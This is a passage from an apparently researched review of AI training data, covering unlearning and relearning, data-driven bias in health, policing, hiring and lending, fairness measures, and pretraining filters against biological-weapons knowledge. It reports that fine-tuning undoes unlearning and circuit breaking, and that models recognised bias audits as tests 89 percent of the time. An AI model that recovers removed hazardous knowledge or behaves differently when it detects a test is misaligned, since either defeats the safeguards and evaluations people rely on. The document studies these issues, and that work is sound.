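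Researchers have usually tested unlearning by asking the model about the forget set and checking that it fails. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also briefly fine-tuned the model afterward. They used Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. After 100 successive removal requests, carried out by gradient ascent, accuracy had fallen from 78.9 to 9.1 percent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 6.2 percent on the retain set. A short round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought accuracy back to 80.0 and 65.0 percent, respectively.

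Fine-tuning on the forget set shows the model the removed material again, so some recovery would be expected even after real deletion. This does not fully explain the recovery, because a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and the model's internal activations had barely changed in the cases that recovered. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output layer can ruin a model's answers while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one retrained without the material. The retrained model resisted relearning best, while models treated with older methods relearned the material quickly and a newer method slowed this down.

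Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also bring back removed knowledge. This matters more in practice, because companies routinely fine-tune models for reasons unrelated to the deleted material. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) removed news articles from a model and then trained it on general instructions, which were unlikely to contain any of that news. The model's score on questions about the removed articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. Part of the rise may be because the model recovered some general question-answering ability that unlearning had damaged, but its score on the articles it was supposed to keep rose by only about two points. Word-for-word recall of the removed articles hardly returned (12.3 to 14.3), so the method may be better at preventing verbatim copying than at removing knowledge of the facts.

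*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces much of this relearning to sentence structure. Harmless training text can revive forgotten material if its sentences have the same structure, even when the topic is different, so developers can't easily screen for it.

Xu and colleagues did find one method whose effect seemed to last. It changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget set. Accuracy on that set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and recovered only to 31.5 percent after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The method also reduced accuracy on the retain set by 14 percentage points, and most of that loss was permanent. They tested the method only against fine-tuning on retained or unrelated data, and an attacker with a tenth of the forget set might have recovered more of the lost accuracy.

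Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that much of this work should not be called unlearning. They would keep the word for methods whose result is close to a model retrained without a specified dataset, and use words such as "suppression" for teaching a model not to answer. The distinction matters because a company that tells a customer it has "unlearned" their data could mean either, and only a comparison with a retrained model would show which.

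### Output filters

The developer can also leave the model unchanged and block output that repeats its training data. Xiong and colleagues describe MemFree, which builds a compact index of every short run of tokens in the training data. As the model generates text, MemFree uses the index to reject any token that would complete one of these runs.

A filter that blocks output matching the training data stops exact copies but lets through near-copies, since one changed word breaks the match. It also requires the developer to keep the training data, or an index of it, for comparison. To filter out one person's details, the developer must store the information that the person wanted removed. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run it without the filter.

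### What a deletion request can achieve

Privacy laws in several jurisdictions let people demand that companies erase their data, and researchers often present unlearning as the way to comply. Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, doubt that it can serve this purpose. They argue that removing data from a model's training and keeping information out of its answers are separate tasks, and that doing one does not accomplish the other.

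A model retrained without someone's phone number might still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. It could also infer private facts about that person from patterns in other people's data. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, but it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs that included the character under those licences.

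It is also unclear what the developer should delete. Someone who asks for the removal of their pictures may appear alone in some, with relatives in others and in the background of many more. Software would have to find all these pictures among billions, and deleting the family photos would also delete the relatives' data.

The argument is weaker where the complaint is only that a company used data without permission. Bogen and colleagues accept that retraining without the data might be enough in that case, whatever the model can still infer, but the cost of retraining is an obstacle. Whether the law requires any change to a trained model is disputed. Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators judge whether an effort to suppress information was reasonable, for instance by how hard the information is to extract afterwards.

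Others argue that a model trained with differential privacy needs no unlearning, because any one record has so little effect on it. That is a good argument when a person's details appear in only one training sequence, but it fails when someone's address is on hundreds of pages, and a model is far more likely to have learned that address.

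## How training data produces unequal treatment

Differential privacy and unlearning limit what a model reveals about particular people, but a model that reveals nothing about anyone can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, or give some groups worse outcomes. Training data can cause this in at least five ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Missing groups, past decisions, filters and feedback

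In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up roughly 80 and 86 percent of two face collections then used as standard tests, so a program could score well on them while failing on darker faces. Medical data also underrepresents some groups. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of an algorithm trained mainly on patients of large city hospitals, which may do badly for rural patients. Training a model on other models' output can make rare cases even rarer.

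Data can also include everyone and still record unfair decisions as if they were facts. In 2023, US lenders turned down 16.6 percent of Black applicants for a standard home-purchase loan and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Differences in credit score, income, debt and loan size explain only part of this gap. The rest doesn't prove discrimination, since lenders may consider things the data omits. But a model trained to predict lenders' decisions will learn the unexplained gap too, and learning it will raise the model's measured accuracy.

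Filters can remove text by or about some groups more often than others. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues used software that guesses a text's dialect to check what a list of obscene words had filtered out of Google's C4 dataset. The filter had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English, 32 percent of those in English associated with Hispanic writers and 6.2 percent of those in English associated with White writers. It had also removed an unusually large share of pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including pages that were not sexual.

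A system's decisions can shape the data used to train its next version. Predictive policing software, for example, is trained on recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers patrol. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

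Officers who followed such advice would make new arrests in the same places, and those arrests would support the next prediction. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but last year's records show 55 offences in one and 45 in the other because of where patrols happened to go. If the software now sends 70 percent of patrols to the first district, and each patrol records about the same number of offences, next year's records will show a split of about 70 to 30, which will seem to confirm the forecast. The economist Autor's lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), describe a similar loop in credit, where people on low incomes struggle to get loans, pay higher interest and end up with worse credit records.

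### A health-risk score that predicted cost

The fifth problem is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that developers train on in place of the one they care about. The best-documented case is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the score's inputs, its output and the quantity it predicted. Companies rarely disclose these.

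The software scored patients each year from their insurance claims, without using race. Patients in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for a care programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted their doctor to consider it. The researchers had about 100,000 yearly scores from one academic hospital, along with the patients' health records. At the threshold for automatic qualification, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were also more severe.

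The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The developer had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even insured patients can have trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. Patients who received less treatment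 had lower costs, so the software gave them lower scores than equally ill patients who received more.

Cost was a plausible label because the programme was partly meant to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and the rest of the industry used the same label. To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new versions on the hospital's data, one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The patients ranked highest by the total-cost version accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, and those ranked highest by the illness version accounted for 12.1 percent, so the illness version was also a fairly good guide to spending.

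The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the company kept the data and training method but changed the label to a mixture of illness and cost. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

A model trained on the right label can still learn mostly about access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted a stroke. These predictors mainly identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who seldom do.

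### Three measures of fairness

Whether the health score was fair depends on the measure of fairness. Researchers mostly use three, described here for a system that flags people likely to have some outcome, such as an illness or a new offence.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no flag, the closest equivalent is an equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, where PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Error rates are equal if the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR) each match across groups. The FPR is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the system flags, and the FNR is the share of people *with* it whom the system misses. Demographic parity requires only that the system flag the same share of each group.

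The health score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. Calibration and error rates both compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so a biased system can pass either test if the record is biased. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the outcome, but that also means it doesn't account for real differences in illness between groups.

### Why the measures conflict

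The conflict between these measures became well known through COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements could be true and that, in this population, the disparity ProPublica reported largely followed from the label's equal accuracy.

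Take a group in which a share *p* will have the outcome, known as the base rate. The system catches a share 1 − FNR of these people, so correctly flagged people make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. They are a share PPV of everyone flagged, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives

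FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ under this formula. The table shows an example in which both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
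| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, and the system misses the same share of real cases in each. But people who will never have the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. The system also fails demographic parity, because it flags half of Group A and a fifth of Group B.

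In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate, the formula would give a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was larger because the false-negative rates also differed.

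### What the result leaves open

The formula rules out exact equality on all three numbers unless the base rates are equal or the system never wrongly flags anyone, but it does not determine how far apart the numbers must be. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues point out that people usually tolerate small differences in practice. Using formulas and five real datasets, they found many models that came close to equality on all three measures at once, even when base rates differed moderately.

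If two groups have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and both have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 0.2, their false-positive rates are 20 and 13.3 percent. If the first group instead has a PPV of 0.825 and an FNR of 0.225, and the second has a PPV of 0.775 and an FNR of 0.175, the false-positive rates become 16.4 and 16.0 percent, which few people would call unequal. With base rates of 50 and 20 percent, the same five-point differences in PPV and FNR only narrow the gap in false-positive rates from 15 points to about 10.5. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves a related limit for approximate fairness, and that limit loosens gradually as the tolerances grow.

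A designer can also require the risk score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on it to have equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that both can hold. If the groups' base rates differ, though, equal error rates make a flag less likely to be correct for the group with the lower base rate.

The result also does not show that a gap in false-positive rates is harmless, or which measure should be given up. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false-positive rates are a poor guide to how well a system treats a group, because they depend on how many low-risk people the group contains. If police arrested another 500 people from Group A over trivial matters, and the system correctly flagged none of them, the false-positive rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent without making anyone in the group better off.

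The strongest reply to that argument is that the recorded base rates may be inaccurate. Courts can only count the offences that police detect, so part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent may come from policing. The formula uses the recorded rates as if they were accurate, and the mathematics can't establish whether they are.

### Language models in hiring

Developers don't pick a single label, such as cost, for a language model, so researchers test the finished model instead. They usually adapt a method from labour economics in which economists send out identical applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 real job applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

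*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models with 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

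Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining taught models the pattern in the historical data and that later post-training overcorrected, but they did not test this. Their study included only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a shift between generations is weaker than it may look from the number of pairs. A screener that favours Black applicants because of their names still treats people unequally.

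Keita and colleagues found a different result for pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, most of them older, estimated each candidate's salary. Under the main instructions, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference averaged $899.

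The versions also contained stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it explained a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less. Differences by race were less consistent.

The newest models show smaller differences when only the name changes. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 basic profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-sounding names were rated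 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance after that correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about as much as any demographic effect or more.

The experiment also shows how easily a test can fail to detect bias. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as ties every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness test 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, which cut this figure to 2 percent. An earlier study had reported a ranking penalty in charitable aid. Their design could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage. It also could not show what happens when something other than a name reveals a candidate's background.

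### Lending and medicine

Agarwal and colleagues tested such a signal in lending. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each one with a copy that placed the applicant in a mostly White area of the same city with a similar relative income. The prompt gave the area's minority share but never the applicant's race. Four small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then approved or denied each version.

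Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-area version of an application more often than the other version in every state and group tested. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where it denied 54.7 percent of the minority-area versions and 34.0 percent of the others. Qwen2.5 7B had smaller but frequent gaps, and Mistral 7B had almost none. When the models, including Mistral, denied both versions, they usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one, which could make it harder for that applicant to get approved next time. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap.

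These effects are large, but a lender would probably see smaller ones. The researchers gave the models an explicit minority percentage, which a careful lender would leave out, and used only applications that a human lender had already denied. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer, larger models with names as the only signal and found no clear gap in lending. The two studies used different models and different signals, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

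Medical studies also conflict. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by the patient's name. None of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The findings on opioid decisions were less certain, because the first of the two experiments could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of one configuration's answers and 93 percent of another's.

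Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a study in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and produced 1.7 million answers. For some patients labelled as LGBTQIA+, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified. Patients labelled as high-income got more recommendations for advanced scans. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

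These findings are compatible if models handle race and sex more carefully than income, housing or sexuality. They may also differ because a mental health referral is a broader question than a pain score. In another test, *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models gave different urgency ratings for identical symptoms depending on the patient's economic status, mostly to protect poorer patients. Only one did so reliably when the prompt gave a postcode instead of the patient's status. In contrast, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the Chinese model Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

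The way people write may also reveal their background. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that language models gave different medical, legal and salary advice depending on how users wrote, even when users said nothing about who they were. Tests that only swap names would not detect this difference.

Some disagreement comes from the tests. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of exact repeats, and in 17.9 percent where the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. Researchers who ignore this instability can mistake random variation for bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, reports that experts agreed on the right answer in only 67 percent of triage cases, against 92 percent in lending. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten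 testing tools on ten leading models. The tools detected bias but did not all rank the same model as worst. A buyer who chooses a model because it came first in one such test has little reason to expect it to be the fairest in another.

### Whether more data helps

All these experiments measure finished models. To find out what the amount of data does, researchers need to compare systems whose data changed.

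After the 2018 face study, all three companies released new versions of their programs. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data. It had also changed the program itself, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement, but the result is consistent with the programs having needed more examples of the people they misclassified.

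Training image models on larger web datasets can worsen some biases and reduce others. Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, with a successor five times its size, drawn from the same kind of web crawl. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger collection. In 2024 they tested 14 image models, each trained on one of the two datasets, by having them match photographs of faces to labels, including "criminal". Training on the bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling a Black man a criminal by 65 percent in the larger models but lowered it by 20 percent in the smaller ones. Models trained on the bigger dataset were also less likely to label people as apes.

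Collecting more data does not fix every kind of unequal treatment, and the health score is the clearest example. Its bias appeared in one hospital's records and again in the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, because cost understated illness in both. Adding records of the wrong quantity only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise. Extra data should help when a group has too few examples, provided the new data includes that group. It does little to correct unfair past decisions or a bad label, and a filter that discards a dialect will also discard it from a larger crawl.

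### Remedies and their cost in privacy

Reweighting counts some training examples more than others. In a common version, each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

(share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both

Suppose a company's records show that it hired 480 of 800 male applicants and 40 of 200 female applicants, or 52 percent overall. Each hired woman's record gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.52 ÷ 0.04 = 2.6, and each hired man's gets 0.8 × 0.52 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.87. After the same calculation for rejected applicants, the weighted records show a hiring rate of 52 percent for both sexes. The weighting makes sense if the original difference in hiring rates was unfair, but it would hide a real difference in qualifications.

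Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared several remedies on US census survey data, predicting outcomes such as income and employment. One remedy sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize error rates. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, so it equalized error rates mostly by making the model worse for everyone. Tomar also counted how often a method that narrowed a gap by race or sex made things worse for some combination of the two, such as Black women. Reweighting and another method that alters the training data did so in 30 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent when Tomar only retrained the ordinary model with a different random seed.

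These methods require data on group membership, such as race or sex, and most institutions' records are incomplete. Someone has to collect or guess the missing information, and anti-discrimination and privacy laws may conflict on whether they should. Some of Tomar's results suggest that partial records are still very useful. Hiding some of the group labels during training changed the recommended remedy less often than rerunning the whole comparison did. But Tomar kept every label for the final test, which an institution without them could not do. When no labels remained for training, the methods that depended on them had no effect.

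Reweighting can also put the privacy of the people it is meant to help at risk. Giving one woman's record a weight of 2.6 makes it affect the parameters as strongly as if it appeared 2.6 times in training, so the model is more likely to memorize it. The effect is probably slight at that weight, but it could be serious for a group so rare that each record needs a weight of 50.

A better label often requires more sensitive data. The corrected health score had to predict flare-ups of chronic illness, whereas the original needed only a total bill, although the software already used diagnoses as inputs. The conflict with privacy is most direct when developers collect more data about an under-represented group, because its members have to give up more information than anyone else. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, note that privacy risk rises as data becomes more detailed and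 as organizations link it across sources. They propose that regulators cap a combined measure of risk, including unfairness and poor documentation, and let companies choose their mix of data beneath the cap. A single cap would count privacy and fairness risks together, but someone would still have to decide how much extra exposure for one group a more accurate model justifies.

Differential privacy does not easily resolve this, because its noise hides patterns that few examples share. A developer who adds records from a small group and then trains with differential privacy may lose much of their benefit. Developers can feasibly collect enough records from women, or from speakers of a widely spoken dialect, for the pattern to show through the noise, but this may be impossible for people with a rare disease or a community of a few thousand.

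## Harmful content in training data and the effects of filtering it out

Training data can also make a model dangerous to people who appear nowhere in it. To predict the text of virology papers well, a language model has to learn some virology. Text also shapes a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. The web contains messages from both swindlers and honest advisers, and a model learns to continue both. Its later training and the user's prompt influence which of them its answers resemble. Filtering the data is fairly effective at keeping specialist knowledge out of a model but much less effective at controlling its disposition. Abusive images have been difficult even to find in the data.

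### Keeping biological knowledge out

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. As with most unlearning, the knowledge stays in the parameters, and a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the training data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

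Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had picked out of papers related to biological threats. In the second, a small classifier decided which flagged documents to discard. Checking documents against the list takes little computing power, and in one test it caught 98 percent of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. For the web text, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the list flagged, 8.4 percent of documents. For the last 50 billion tokens of their best model's training data, they used both stages, which removed about 5 percent. The classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

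The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They excluded about a third of the questions because three other models could answer them from the answer options alone. Random guessing on the rest would score about 25 percent. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
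|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology (WMDP-Bio) | 43.6 | 33.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Guessing a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 55.2 | 55.8 |

Filtering removed about half of the model's margin over random guessing on the test and left its general ability almost unchanged. On a harder version of the test, where models could not compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

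The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed clearly below the unfiltered one. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a little of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models.

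The 305-million-token attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes the test questions, which an attacker would not need.

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on other tests. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 to 5.8 points, but accuracy had little room to fall because it was already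 close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Their experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was the best of their classifiers at sorting sample documents. But when they added it as a second check on the real data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Language models had written the sample documents, which probably differed too much from real web pages.

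### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents means either discarding useful text or leaving harmful fragments behind, and a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases on English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to be dangerous. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In the most thorough version, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss.

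In one study, models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and about the same in other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's.

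This is encouraging because many other risks in training data grow with model size. But the largest commercial models have more than a thousand times as many parameters, so applying the trend to them is a long extrapolation. Medicine is also a large subject with its own vocabulary, whereas dangerous biology is harder to separate from useful biology.

Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.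 If that is right, the model can't tell dangerous questions from harmless ones within the filtered subject.

### Facts a model can look up

A filtered model can still use a fact that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which worked on the project. Filtering might therefore protect very little once models can do their own research with a search engine.

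The paper responds that anyone who can give a model a search tool can use the tool themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a single published fact, but much less convincing for an agent that reads hundreds of papers, reconciles them and works out why an experiment failed, because most of that agent's help comes from its reasoning. Filtering may still make such an agent worse at knowing what to search for. The experiment could not show this because it gave the model the right abstract.

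Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, none of the defences worked. A company that runs a model on its own servers has more options, because it controls which tools the model can use. EleutherAI suggests that such companies could give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered knowledge.

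Developers of downloadable models have no such control. O'Brien, the lead researcher, has written that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. The worry has some basis, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters.

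Companies say little about their filters. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed similar statements in 2025 and found no precise account of what a company had removed or how it had checked the effect. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the filters are.

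### Restricting the most hazardous biological data

Some biological models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot refuse a request because they have no representation of the user's intent. Filtering therefore matters more for them, and some developers have left viruses out of their training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 both did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers excluded viral data. But when some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about other such viruses improved. The AI Security Institute tested filtering on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily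 durable against fine-tuning.

If anyone can download the filtered-out data and add it back, it makes sense to control the data as well as the models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | Data covered |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority and would stay unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
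| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or evade detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

Researchers who use the most sensitive data would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to secured computers that hold the data, and only checked results could leave. The parameters of a model trained on high-hazard data would have to stay inside. OpenSAFELY, a secure platform for research on patient records in England, already works roughly this way, but such environments are still unproven for large training runs.

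The proposal also appeared in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 researchers have endorsed such controls, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers who exclude viral data currently have to make their best guess because no expert-backed guidance exists. In testimony to the US Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended that the White House science office draw up a framework.

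Other proposals include controls outside the training data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking the people who use the finished tools, with stricter checks for riskier tools. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats data as one part of prevention, alongside screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels depend on the untested assumption that the most dangerous data comes from experiments linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Some models already predict how well viruses will do from their sequences alone. If larger models can do this generally, the levels would need revising.

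Another objection is that the rules could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how they would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Someone would still have to decide whether an outbreak was significant, which is often unclear in the early days. The rules would also mainly affect newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the web.

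### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

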